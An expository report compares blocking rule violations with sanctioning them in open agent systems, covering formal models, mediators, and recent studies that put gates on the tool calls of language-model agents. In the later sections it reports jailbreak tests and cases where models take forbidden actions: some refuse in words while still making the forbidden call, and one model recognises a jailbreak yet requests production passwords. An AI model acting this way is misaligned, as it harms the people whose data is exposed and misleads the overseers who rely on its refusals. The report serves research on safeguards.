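# Regimentation versus enforcement of norms in open agent systems

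## The difference between blocking a violation and punishing one

Regimentation and enforcement are two ways for the operator of a computer system to get independent software agents to follow its rules. An operator who regiments a rule makes it impossible to break, usually by checking each action before it takes effect and blocking any that the rule forbids. An operator who enforces a rule leaves agents able to break it, but watches for violations and penalises the agents responsible. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on the formal analysis of institutions, illustrates the difference with train tickets. A barrier keeps anyone without a ticket off the platform, whereas a fine lets people board without one and makes them pay afterwards. However, the barrier also stops a passenger who found the ticket machine broken, and a passenger who never meets a guard isn't fined.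 Anyone who runs a market, platform or network that admits other people's software has to choose between the two methods for each rule.

### Agents, open systems and norms

An agent is an entity that can act on its surroundings. King adopts a common definition of an artificial agent as software that acts in an environment to meet its own goals, which its designer often sets. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents, and it is open when agents built by different parties can enter and leave it.

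In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give three marks of an open system: the members' internal design is not public, they need not share a measure of success, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions. Members may break a rule by mistake or because it serves their own goals. An operator who sees only the act often cannot tell which, so Artikis and colleagues write their rules purely in terms of what an outside observer can see.

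In *Characterizing Artificial Socio-Cognitive Technical Systems*, Christiaanse, Ghose and colleagues call agents "opaque" when the system cannot access their decision-making and internal states. They add that agents have their own motives and are not necessarily competent or benevolent. King lists two ways to regiment the ticket rule: programming the agents so that they cannot board without paying, and building a barrier at the station. Programming is the most direct way to get a rule followed, but an operator who has no access to the agents' code can only build the barrier.

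An agent usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, compares their relation to that between a business owner and the accountant who prepares the owner's government filing. The owner answers for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. Similarly, when an agent places an order in an electronic market, its principal bears the consequences.

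A norm is a rule about what agents in a system must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). None of these is the same as an ability. Artikis and colleagues distinguish between what an agent is physically capable of, what it is permitted to do, and its institutional power, meaning its capacity to bring about an official result. Anybody can bang a table with a mallet, but doing so closes a meeting only if that person has the power to close it.

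An invented marketplace will serve as the standing example. Trading agents buy and sell goods there for their principals. The marketplace holds each agent's money in an account, and every bid and payment passes through its software. It has three norms:

- An agent must never bid more than its balance.
- A seller must deliver within seven days of payment.
- An agent must not divide the market with a rival, for instance by leaving the northern customers to the rival and keeping the southern ones.

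The bidding norm prohibits a single act, which the operator can check against a number it already holds. The delivery norm obliges an agent to deliver by a deadline, so the agent breaks it by letting the deadline pass without delivering. The market-division norm prohibits an agreement, which two agents could reach without sending any messages through the marketplace. These differences affect what an operator can block and what it can see.

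### Where the distinction comes from

The term "regimentation" comes from a 1993 chapter by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, whose concern was wider than software agents. *Normative Systems*, a later paper on the policies of information systems, quotes the chapter's general position, which covers law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation together. Artikis and colleagues adopt that perspective and explain that in all these normative systems, what is the case can differ from what ought to be the case.

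Jones and Sergot (1995; earlier version 1992) address the same gap in a companion piece, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, using the library regulations of Imperial College as their example. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. They argued that a designer has to take it seriously, in some form, as soon as the designer must state explicitly the difference between the ideal and the actual. If a description of the library covers only borrowers who return their books on time, it doesn't specify what the librarian should do when a borrower fails to.

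Regimentation prevents agents from violating a norm. Artikis and colleagues, including Sergot, describe it as the general strategy of designing mechanisms that force compliance and eliminate forbidden behaviour. In an automated auction, for example, the software can block the transmission of a forbidden bid, or the designers can change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one arrives but has no effect. The bidding agent might not notice the difference, since its bid fails to change the price in both cases. They say sanctions are needed because the opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited.

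The component that refuses actions is called a governor, controller or gate, among other names, in the literature; this report uses "mediator" for all of them. A mediator stands between the agent and the effect of its action. A monitor observes actions and reports violations but does not stop them. The marketplace could use the program that compares a bid with a balance as a mediator, which rejects the bid, or as a monitor, which lets the bid through and notifies whoever imposes fines.

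Noriega and colleagues also credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot. Under regimentation, agents are unable to violate a constraint, whereas under enforcement they can violate it but choose not to. A constraint that nobody can break, they argue, is less like a norm than a physical law such as the conservation of energy. Regimentation removes the agent's own decision about whether to comply, so on this view only enforcement governs agents as autonomous parties. The argument is partly about terminology, and an operator who wants no overdrawn bids may not care whether the rule counts as a norm.

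### The two methods in one model

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, put both methods into a single formal picture. They treat the system as a set of states with transitions between them, where a transition is an action that takes the system from one state to the next. The states form a game tree. At each branching point it is some agent's turn to move, and each end point carries a payoff for the agent. A norm then adds a label to the tree. Its general form is

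pre → [a] viol

and it reads: wherever the condition *pre* holds, doing action *a* always leads to a violation state. For the bidding norm, *pre* could be "the agent's balance is 100" and *a* could be "bid 120".

The label alone doesn't change what agents can do or what they gain by doing it. Getting them to comply is a separate task, which Grossi and colleagues call the norm implementation problem. They hold that a designer can study it apart from the question of which norms to have, so if one method fails, the designer can replace it without changing the norm. They concede that a designer choosing norms should consider how each could be implemented, since a norm that nobody follows can undermine faith in the whole system.

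The smallest game has one agent and one decision. Violating the norm has a payoff of 1 and complying has a payoff of 0, so an agent that follows its payoffs will violate the norm. In a marketplace, for example, an agent with a balance of 100 would bid 120 and win goods it cannot pay for, rather than stay within its balance.

To regiment the norm, the operator deletes the violating transition. Write Rₐ for the set of all pairs of states (w, w′) such that action *a* leads from w to w′. The new set is

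R′ₐ = Rₐ − {(w, w′) : *pre* holds at w and *viol* holds at w′}

The subtraction removes only the violating cases of the action, so the agent can still bid 120 in any state where its balance covers the bid. In the small game, only the branch with a payoff of 0 remains, so the agent takes it.

Grossi and colleagues work through this in the blocks world, an old textbook exercise in which a robot arm stacks blocks and can move a block only if nothing sits on top of it. They start from a looser version, where the arm can also move a block that has others on it, and label that move a violation. Deleting the violating moves restores the textbook version exactly. On this reading, what looks like a physical limit on the arm is a regimented norm, which fits Noriega and colleagues' comparison with physical law.

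An electronic institution is an organised setting, such as an auction house, whose designers specify the roles agents can fill, the ways they can interact, the scenes in which they meet and the rules that bind them. AMELI, a platform for running such institutions, lets agents carry out only the actions that the rules allow. Grossi and colleagues cite it as a typical case of regimentation, the first technique that multi-agent researchers used to implement norms.

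Enforcement changes the payoffs but not the tree's states, transitions or violation labels. If the marketplace charges a fine of 2 for every overbid, the payoff for overbidding becomes 1 − 2 = −1, compared with 0 for staying within the balance, so an agent that maximizes its payoff complies.

| Version of the game | Bid 120 (violation) | Stay within 100 (compliance) | Move of an agent that follows its payoffs |
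|---|---|---|---|
| Norm stated, nothing done | 1 | 0 | Bids 120 |
| Regimentation | No such move | 0 | Stays within 100 |
| Enforcement with a fine of 2 | −1 | 0 | Stays within 100 |

The exact numbers do not matter much. Grossi and colleagues get the same result by setting the compliant payoff to 1 and the violating payoff to 0, so a reward for compliance would work as well as a fine. They require that some lawful end point give the agent a higher payoff than any violation does. They call this perfect enforcement because the change in payoff follows every violation. If some violations go undetected, a fine of 2 may be too small.

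The bottom two rows of the table lead to the same behaviour but rest on different assumptions. Deleting a move works on any agent, including a confused or malicious one, whereas changing a payoff works only on an agent that compares payoffs and acts on the comparison. Grossi and colleagues assume game-theoretic agents and leave mental states out of the model, which they acknowledge is a simplification. It hides a difficulty in open systems, where the operator knows the size of the fine but not how much it matters to an opaque agent or to the principal behind it.

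### Between and beyond the two

The model also allows a variant that blocks outcomes but leaves the action itself available. Grossi and colleagues call it a retarded precondition, a condition that the system checks only after the agent has acted. Their example is a norm against throwing a six. Ordinary regimentation would have to forbid throwing the die, since nobody knows beforehand how it will land. With a retarded precondition, the agent throws the die, and the system undoes the throw if it lands on a six. Databases do something similar when they accept an update provisionally and undo it on finding a conflicting one. In the marketplace, the operator could accept a bid provisionally and cancel it at settlement if the account lacks the funds. This method is more flexible than a flat ban, but it works only if the operator can undo the action, which is easy for a ledger entry and much harder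 for a lorry-load of goods.

Someone has to impose fines, so Grossi and colleagues add a second player to the game, an enforcer, who moves after the agent and either punishes or rewards it. The enforcer is subject to norms too, which require it to punish violators and not to punish those who comply. In their example, the enforcer receives 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it. The agent receives 1 if the enforcer rewards it and 0 if the enforcer punishes it, whatever the agent did. An agent that breaks the norm therefore escapes punishment only if the enforcer neglects its duty, which reduces the enforcer's payoff from 1 to 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching alone, the agent complies and the enforcer does its duty.

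This result depends on the enforcer's payoffs, which someone also has to arrange. Implementing one norm has created further norms that need implementing. Grossi and colleagues observe that this sequence has no end in principle, unless at some level the operator regiments the remaining norms or enforces them automatically. They also report an earlier proposal by Boella and van der Torre, in which enforcers control one another and do not collude. The marketplace has a simpler option because it holds the agents' money. Its software can deduct the fine from an agent's account, and the agent cannot refuse. Enforcement of the bidding norm would then depend on regimentation of the payment, so the two methods are less opposed than the contrast between them suggests.

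### A warning about the word "enforcement"

Writers in neighbouring fields use "enforcement" to mean regimentation, and some use it for both methods. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), from research on monitors for running programs, uses the word for suppressing unwanted actions, which is regimentation. Alechina and colleagues (2015) and most papers on language-model agents also write "enforcement" where Jones and Sergot would have written "regimentation". Artikis and colleagues mention the "enforced obligations" of Minsky and Ungureanu, which a dedicated regimentation device carries out if the agents do not. Even Noriega and colleagues, who call the second method "regulation", write in the same chapter of constraints "whose enforcement is regimented".

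From here on, "enforcement" means leaving violations possible, then detecting and sanctioning them, whatever term a particular paper uses. When a paper's wording is unclear, the method counts as regimentation if a forbidden action never takes effect.

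## The case for blocking violations with a mediator

The case for regimentation in open systems depends mostly on mediators, because an operator who cannot inspect the agents can still control the channel they act through. If every bid, payment and message must pass through a mediator that the operator runs, the mediator can block the forbidden ones, no matter who built the agent that sent them.

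The first argument for blocking violations with a mediator is that the operator needs to know little about the agents. A fine works only on an agent that weighs its losses, but a marketplace can reject a bid of 120 from an account holding 100 whether the bidder is greedy, has a bug or has been hijacked.

Blocking a violation also prevents the harm it would cause. If a bidder wins an auction with a bid they can't cover, they displace a buyer who could have paid, and a later fine doesn't rerun the auction. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, noting that people can filter or ignore a harmful text, but a forbidden action may be irreversible once it executes.

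The other participants benefit too. A seller who sees a bid can rely on the money being there, without knowing who built the bidding agent or checking its credit. Under a system of fines, the seller can only assume that most bids are good and has to plan for some that aren't.

### What a mediator does with each action

A mediator handles an action in roughly this order:

1. The agent submits the action to the mediator. It should have no other route to the auction, the accounts or the other agents.
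2. The mediator looks up the sender's role. A registered buyer may bid, for example, but an agent that has only come to watch may not.
3. It compares the action with the current state, such as whether the auction is still open and how much money the buyer has.
4. It checks the history if the rule depends on it. A marketplace might refuse bids from a buyer that has already backed out of two sales that day.
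5. It forwards the action, alters it or refuses it. Altering could mean cutting a bid of 120 down to 100.
6. It updates the state, so that the next check takes account of what has just happened.

A mediator that blocks bids a buyer cannot cover must keep track of the money committed to earlier bids. Suppose a buyer with 100 in its account bids 80 in each of two auctions. If the mediator compared each bid only with the account balance, it would forward both, and the buyer could owe 160. To prevent this, the mediator has to set 80 aside when it forwards the first bid and compare the second with the remaining 20.

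Some component therefore has to store the roles, balances and histories. Two classic designs from research on multi-agent systems put them in different places.

AMELI, the platform for electronic institutions that Esteva and colleagues presented in 2004, gives each agent its own mediator, called a governor. The agent sends all its messages to its governor and never contacts another agent directly. The governor passes a message on only if the agent's role permits it at that point in the scene, such as an auction. The governor also keeps track of its own agent, including the scenes it has joined and the obligations it has taken on. A scene manager keeps the state of each scene, and an institution manager records which agents have entered and which scenes are running.

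Minsky and Ungureanu's Law-Governed Interaction (2000) also places a mediator, called a controller, in front of each agent, but it has no central manager. All members of a group operate under the same law. Each controller keeps a control state, which is a record about its own agent only. When the agent sends a message, or one arrives for it, the controller applies the law to the event and the record to determine whether to forward, deliver or drop the message, or change the record. A message between two agents passes through both of their controllers. No controller has to read another agent's record, so the group can grow without one component handling all the traffic. The shared law also helps with predictability, because an agent that receives a message knows which rules bound the sender.

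The marketplace's balance rule fits this design well. The control state needs one number, *available*, which starts at the agent's balance of 100, and the law needs three clauses:

- When the agent sends a bid of *b*, check whether *b* ≤ *available*. If so, subtract *b* from *available* and forward the bid. If not, return a refusal.
- When the auction sends notice that the agent's bid of *b* has lost, add *b* back to *available* and deliver the notice.
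- When the auction sends notice that the bid has won, pay the seller *b* out of the money set aside and deliver the notice.

Suppose the agent bids 80. Its controller forwards the bid and lowers *available* from 100 to 20, so it refuses a bid of 30 in another auction. When a rival outbids the agent in the first auction and the notice arrives, *available* returns to 100 and the agent can bid 30. The controller refuses a bid of 120 at every stage. The second clause has to accept notices only from the auction itself, since otherwise a colluding agent could release the money by sending false ones.

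The rule is easy to apply this way because it concerns a single agent's money. A cap on the combined spending of five agents with the same principal would be harder to apply, since each controller has access only to its own agent's record. The controllers would have to consult a shared total, which would partly reintroduce the central component that the design avoids.

### Changing the agents behind the mediator

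If a mediator needs no theory of motives, its guarantees should hold even when someone replaces or damages the agents. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated settlement whose inhabitants draw water and mine and haul ore. The settlement's software checks every attempted act against the state of the world, regardless of who is acting or what the agent believes. It records valid acts in a permanent ledger, and it refuses invalid ones and gives a reason.

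The researchers left these checks alone and interfered with the agents. They disabled the filter that determines which observations become beliefs, stopped agents mid-task and restarted them, and replaced the whole population with agents run by a language model. Behaviour changed a great deal, but the ledger never split into rival versions, and the software never accepted the same piece of work twice. The language-model agents kept no memory of their own, yet after a restart they could pick up their duties from the ledger.

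In the harshest test, the researchers told the agents about a batch of goods that had never existed. Agents that trusted the source each week made around 900 attempts per run to act on the goods, 5,455 over six runs, and the software refused every one. Agents that distrusted the source made no such attempts. The mediator kept the falsehood out of the ledger but did not stop the agents that believed it from wasting their effort.

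Marsden and colleagues built the system to refuse invalid acts, so an obvious objection is that the experiment only confirmed the design. They reply that engineers still test whether databases stay consistent under load, even though databases are designed to do so. The check against false claims went untested, because the language-model agents claimed to have finished a duty 2,581 times and were right each time. A more serious limit is that no agent was searching for a way round the ledger. The experiment supports the claim about motives for agents that are confused, deceived or badly designed, but leaves it open for a capable adversary.

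### Gates on tool calls

The model in a language-model agent cannot send an email or change a database by itself. It produces a tool call, a request that names a piece of software and the inputs to give it, and ordinary code carries out the request. A mediator fits naturally between the request and its execution.

AgentSpec, a language by Wang and colleagues for writing such gates, builds each rule from a trigger (the event that activates the rule), a predicate (the condition to test) and an enforcement (what the system does when the condition holds). For the balance rule, the trigger would be a call to the bidding tool, the predicate would be "the amount exceeds the available balance", and the enforcement would be to refuse the call. This structure closely matches the general form of a norm in Grossi and colleagues' model, with the trigger as the action *a* and the predicate as the condition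 *pre*. Cartagena and Teixeira credit AgentSpec with preventing over 90% of unsafe executions.

Some violations do not show in any single call. An agent may have permission to read a confidential database and permission to send email, and only the combination leaks the data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a policy over the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far:

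π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P its path, s\* the action it proposes and Σ a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate the policy. Most practical policies return only 0 or 1. For example, a policy on approvals returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval. A policy on data leaks can return values in between. If the most sensitive data read so far ranks 3 on a scale that ends at 5, sending anything outside scores 3/5.

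The record Σ matters when a rule spans several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory and trading agents apart, and neither agent's path alone shows that information has passed between them.

A component called the policy engine runs all the policies before each action and combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

This is the probability that the action violates at least one policy, if the policies are independent. Depending on v, the engine lets the action through, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person) or blocks it and ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues require each policy to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can reproduce any decision.

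They use this framework to compare gates with the more common ways of controlling an agent. Under it, ordinary access control is a simple policy that depends only on who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, not on the path. An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy in this sense. Telling an agent never to send emails without approval makes such an email less likely, but if the agent proposes one anyway, nothing stops it. They similarly distinguish gates that an agent consults voluntarily from gates that it cannot skip, and say that only the latter give guarantees.

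The paper presents a framework but no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, which sells the implementation the paper describes. But the argument about prompts doesn't depend on that implementation and can be checked against Cartagena and Teixeira's data.

In an open system, parties other than the operator also have rules to apply. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a gate that checks an action against three things: the agent's permissions, its owner's rules of conduct, and the receiving site's description of what the action does. The gate then applies the strictest of the three verdicts. For instance, an agent may have permission to issue refunds up to some amount, while its owner still wants a manager to approve certain ones. Such a gate would let a principal in the marketplace limit its own agent more tightly than the marketplace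 does.

### What happened when researchers switched gates on

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in six regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. In each field, seven scenarios pressed the model to take a forbidden action, such as pulling confidential patient records. Most used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. They also varied the model's standing instructions, which were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, including controls with harmless requests.

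The experiments ran in three modes. In the unmonitored mode, tool calls went straight to mock tools. In the observe mode, software logged forbidden calls but let them through. In the enforce mode, the software blocked those calls, sent the model a denial message and removed personal data from tool outputs.

The effect of the instructions supports Kaptein and colleagues' point about prompts. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80%. Safety instructions raised these rates to 73% and 95%, but GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in more than a quarter of runs. Refusals were also an unreliable sign of safety. Even with safety instructions, the researchers found 219 runs in which a model declined the request in its reply but made the forbidden call anyway.

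Blocking forbidden calls did not detectably reduce attempts to make them. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden call differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the unmonitored and enforce modes, and no model showed a significant change. With about 252 runs per model in each mode, the test could reliably detect only effects of 10 to 13 points, so a smaller effect may exist.

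The design also makes deterrence hard to detect. A model encounters the gate only when the gate refuses a call, and by then the run already counts as containing a forbidden attempt. A model that stopped after one refusal would get the same score as one that kept trying. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that an unannounced gate doesn't discourage the first attempt.

Cartagena and Teixeira counted a leak whenever a model attempted a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its final reply. Under neutral instructions, blocking did reduce leaks for all six models, by between 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31 (GLM-4.7). Averaged over the three modes, GLM-4.7 leaked in 57% of neutral runs. If the other two modes leaked equally often, it still leaked in roughly 36% of runs with the gate on. The measure counts personal data in the reply wherever it came from, so these leaks don't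 necessarily mean that a blocked call got through. Cartagena wrote the gate's software, so an independent replication would be useful.

One run shows why an operator shouldn't assume that agents will restrain themselves. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a jailbreak, but it then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production passwords and keys. The gate was on and refused the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded.

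*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can change a company's database under a written policy. The study ran 2,160 episodes, 540 of them without gates. In 60 of those 540 (11.1%), the agent changed the database when the correct response was to change nothing. All but two of these errors occurred in the airline tasks.

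Im added safeguards in stages. The first had another language model check each proposed change but only recorded its objections. The second sent the objections back to the agent for up to two more tries, then let the last version through. The third blocked any change that still failed, so it is the only one that counts as regimentation. Im found no significant reduction in forbidden changes with the third stage compared with no safeguards. The most favourable result came from gpt-4.1-mini on airline tasks, where 11 matched pairs of episodes had a forbidden change only without the safeguards and 4 had one only with them. For gpt-4.1, there were 9 pairs of each kind.

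Im's gate could fail to reduce forbidden changes because it blocked only what the checking model rejected, and it ended just 15 episodes by blocking. The checker also rejected the wrong things. It read a digest of the conversation that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the line showing that the order could still be changed began at character 950, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times and the gate blocked it. In another, the digest dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Im traced the fault in these two episodes but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

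Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, put a different kind of gate on the same benchmark's airline tasks. A language model translated the airline's policy into 16 rules once, in advance. From then on, ordinary code checked each proposed change against those rules and the actual database. The researchers also tried two weaker arrangements, and ran 100 episodes of each with the model Qwen3-235B:

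| Arrangement | Rule-breaking changes carried out | Share of episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 26 | 0.39 |
| Agent sees what the rules imply | 4 | 0.52 |
| Agent gets a warning it can override | 8 | 0.49 |
| Gate refuses the change | 0 | 0.54 |

The zero is partly true by definition, because the same rules decided what to block and what to count as a violation. The pass rate is better evidence, since the benchmark scores it separately, and the improvement over no gate was significant. However, the pass rates of the three arrangements with rules were too close to tell apart. A second model, Qwen3.6-35B, rarely attempted actions that broke the rules. The gate blocked the few it did attempt, but its pass rate rose only from 0.73 to 0.755. Most of its mistakes were wrong flights or payment details in permitted changes, which the rules could not catch.

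These studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things. Cartagena and Teixeira counted attempts, which a gate doesn't need to reduce. Im counted forbidden changes that went through, and tested a gate that relied on a second model's reading of incomplete evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted changes that broke explicit rules, and their gate could look up the relevant facts. The type of gate seems the most likely explanation for the different results, though the comparison can't establish this because the agents also differed. The case for a mediator's reliability is strong when it applies a definite rule to accurate records, but a mediator that has to rely on another model's judgement can make much the same mistakes as the agent.

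### What a mediator costs

Every action has to wait for the check. Kaptein and colleagues expect this delay to be modest compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next step, because the engine can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it. The summary might record the most sensitive data read so far and whether a person has given approval. But they have not measured the delay, and their argument covers only simple rules. A gate like Im's calls another model before each change to the database, and a gate that asks for human approval has to wait until the person responds.

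Everyone also depends on the mediator. If it fails, the operator has to choose between stopping every agent and letting them act unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, so a fault in the mediator could close the whole marketplace. Running several copies helps, but the copies then have to agree on the state. Otherwise, two copies that both show a balance of 100 could each forward a bid of 80. Kyvvu's shared record has a similar weakness, since it can lag behind when many agents act at once and so miss some violations.

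Refused actions use up capacity too. In Marsden and colleagues' settlement, the original inhabitants made about 40 retries per run at a task that another agent had reserved, because their design made no use of refusals. The language-model agents tried between one and three times. The operator of an open system can't choose which kind of agent joins.

Writing the rules probably takes the most work. They have to allow legitimate actions as well as stop forbidden ones, since a mediator that refuses everything prevents all violations but is useless. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that operators first run a new policy without blocking anything, to see what it would have stopped. Policies can also interfere with each other. Under Kaptein and colleagues' formula, if ten policies each give an action a violation probability of 0.1, the combined score is about 0.65, which might be enough to block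 an action that no single policy would block.

Having a language model write the rules saves labour, but the results are uneven. Zhang and colleagues corrected their rule format after comparing it with the benchmark's own solutions, and the finished gate blocked none of the 49 correct database changes in their tasks. When the model translated the same policy again using the earlier format, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49, mostly because it translated one group of rules more strictly the second time. Without known correct solutions to test against, an operator might not notice such errors until customers complained. Even accurate rules can block an act that the circumstances justify.

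The mediator's records must also be accurate. Zhang and colleagues built another test in which an agent carries out a project step by step while the user changes the plan. With a gate, Qwen3-235B completed 98% of the projects without error, compared with 38% when it had only the conversation. The researchers then introduced errors into the gate's record of which steps were done and which depended on others. An average of fewer than one such error per project cut the success rate to 72%, and about two cut it to 41%. In the marketplace, a wrong balance would similarly cause the mediator to refuse valid bids.

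## The case for allowing violations and sanctioning them

A mediator can refuse a bid that exceeds the buyer's funds, but it can't make a seller ship the goods. Noriega and colleagues start from this problem in ordinary commerce, where nobody can prevent a seller from taking the money and keeping the goods, or a buyer from refusing to pay for an order. Noriega and colleagues consider regimentation "out of the question" in such cases because the parties are autonomous, so they see enforcement as essential. Moving the trade online changes little, because the marketplace runs the bidding software but the seller still holds the goods.

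Enforcement can cover such cases because it doesn't depend on controlling the act. It requires someone to find out afterwards that the seller failed to deliver, and someone able to do something about it. Traders usually rely on a third party for this, such as a government agency, an industry board or someone they have both chosen. Noriega and colleagues observe that traders go without one less often as the stakes rise.

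### Why leave agents the choice

Noriega and colleagues also favour enforcement on principle. They compare an unbreakable constraint to a physical law, and they want rules that leave agents as much freedom as possible to choose their actions. They trace this autonomy to the principals, who answer for what the agents do. Their model of governance allows regimented constraints alongside norms with sanctions, but they think regimentation is viable only in "totally controlled scenarios". Few open systems are totally controlled outside the channel that the operator runs.

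One argument for letting agents break rules is that a principal sometimes has a good reason to do so and accept the penalty. A seller of machine parts may prefer a fine for lateness to shipping a batch it hasn't finished testing, and the buyer may well agree. Another argument is that compliance is informative only if the agent could have done otherwise. A seller with 400 prompt deliveries has passed up 400 chances to keep the buyer's money without delivering, which gives the next buyer some grounds for trust. If an agent has never overbid because a mediator would have refused the bid, its record is no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Neither argument applies to every norm, since a principal probably has no need to bid money it doesn't have.

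In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that rigid rules and security devices are not enough to maintain order in a society of agents, and that the agents also have to watch and correct one another. Mutual correction has a purpose only if misconduct is possible.

In *The Norm Implementation Problem*, Grossi and colleagues also argue that policy makers, who often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, make mistakes themselves and have to write norms for circumstances they can't foresee. Under enforcement, a rational agent can adapt to the circumstances it meets. Grossi and colleagues claim that most people therefore prefer enforcement, at least when the legal system is reliable, but they cite no evidence of this preference. The condition is also demanding, since it covers every step between a violation and a penalty.

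Designers of electronic institutions had worked on that practical problem earlier. In *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena* (Latin for "where there is law, there is punishment"), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) argued that such institutions are viable in open systems only if their norms actually affect what happens there. Their paper concentrates on enforcement and sets out a theory for designing it.

### A late delivery, step by step

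Blocking an overdrawn bid takes a single check, but enforcing the delivery norm takes several steps, often by different parties. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among five capabilities. A detector notices actions that a norm covers, an evaluator decides whether they comply and what sanctions should follow, and an executor applies the sanctions. A controller later checks whether the sanctions worked, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions. The scheme, which comes from *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016), keeps one set of records of the norms and sanctions in force and another of past decisions and their outcomes.

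Suppose a seller in the marketplace receives 60 for a crate of lamps on 1 March, so it has to deliver by 8 March. The crate arrives on 10 March. In NPL(s), the programming language that Yan and colleagues designed for norms and sanctions, the seller's duty would have four parts:

obligation(seller, order stands, crate delivered, 8 March)

The obligation to deliver the crate specifies the agent that has the duty, a condition for the duty to stay in force, the result the agent must bring about, and the deadline. The obligation starts out active. It becomes inactive if the buyer cancels the order, fulfilled if the crate arrives in time, and unfulfilled if the deadline passes first. Here it becomes unfulfilled at the end of 8 March, two days before the crate arrives.

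To apply this rule, the marketplace has to observe what happened. Its own software handles the payment and can record when it went through, but evidence of delivery comes from a courier's scan or the buyer's confirmation, either of which may be wrong. Noriega and colleagues point out that obligations are easier to monitor than prohibitions, because an agent that has fulfilled an obligation often wants to prove it. The marketplace can therefore ask sellers for proof of delivery and treat silence as a failure to deliver. It can't rely on this method to detect two agents that break a prohibition by secretly dividing the market between them, because they have no such reason to report what they did.

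Next, someone has to attribute the missed deadline to a party that can answer for it. Noriega and colleagues regard identification as a prerequisite for regulating interactions. Identifying participants within the software is trivial, since the operator can give each one an account and require a login. Linking the account to a person or firm outside the software is harder. Even once identified, the agent that broke the norm may not be at fault. If the seller handed over the lamps on 2 March and the courier mislaid them for a week, the seller has still missed its deadline.

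The evaluator then judges the case. In NPL(s), a norm refers to a separate sanction rule, which can have a further condition. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent that misses a deadline receives a fine unless it is in an emergency. The marketplace could similarly exempt a seller whose courier admits fault. The evaluator can also consult the history and treat a seller's first late crate in 200 differently from its third this month.

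Suppose the seller has no excuse. Noriega and colleagues distinguish two aims of a sanction and allow for pursuing both. Retribution, in their usage, compensates the party harmed by the violation, while deterrence punishes the violator to discourage further violations. (Elsewhere "retribution" usually means punishing offenders as they deserve.) The marketplace might move 6 from the seller's account to the buyer's and fine the seller another 4. Whether losing 10 deters the seller depends on how much it gains by being late and how often the marketplace catches it.

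None of the five capabilities returns the seller to good standing, but a marketplace that wants to keep its sellers needs a way to do so. For example, it could suspend the seller's new listings until the crate has arrived and the seller has paid, then remove the lapse from the seller's public record after 50 prompt deliveries. Without a way to regain good standing, a seller with a ruined record gains little by delivering on time and may do better to abandon the account. Noriega and colleagues mention a related check, in which the system could require an agent to have no pending obligations before it leaves, but this can't stop a principal from never logging in again.

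### Who applies the sanction

The marketplace can deduct the 10 automatically because it holds the seller's money. Yan and colleagues compare this kind of sanction to the automatic fine for driving through a red light. Automatic sanctions suit norms whose violation can be detected from a record, such as a timestamp, but not norms that call for judgement. For example, if the buyer complains that the lamps don't match their description, somebody has to inspect them.

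An enforcing agent can make such judgements, but it also has to want to do the work. In Grossi and colleagues' game between an agent and its enforcer, the payoffs take care of that:

| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates the norm | Agent 1, enforcer 0 | Agent 0, enforcer 1 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, enforcer 0 | Agent 1, enforcer 1 |

If all the enforcer's payoffs were 0 instead, it would have no preference between punishing and rewarding, and the agent could not rely on either. Investigating complaints also takes effort in practice. If that effort reduced the enforcer's payoff by 2, doing its duty would leave it with −1, and it would do better to ignore every complaint.

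The game leaves out bribes. Under its payoffs, no bribe would benefit both sides, because a violator gains 1 by escaping punishment and the enforcer loses 1 by letting it escape. If an unpunished violation were worth 3 to the agent, any bribe between 1 and 3 would benefit both. As violations become more profitable, the operator has to pay its enforcers more to keep them honest, or watch them more closely.

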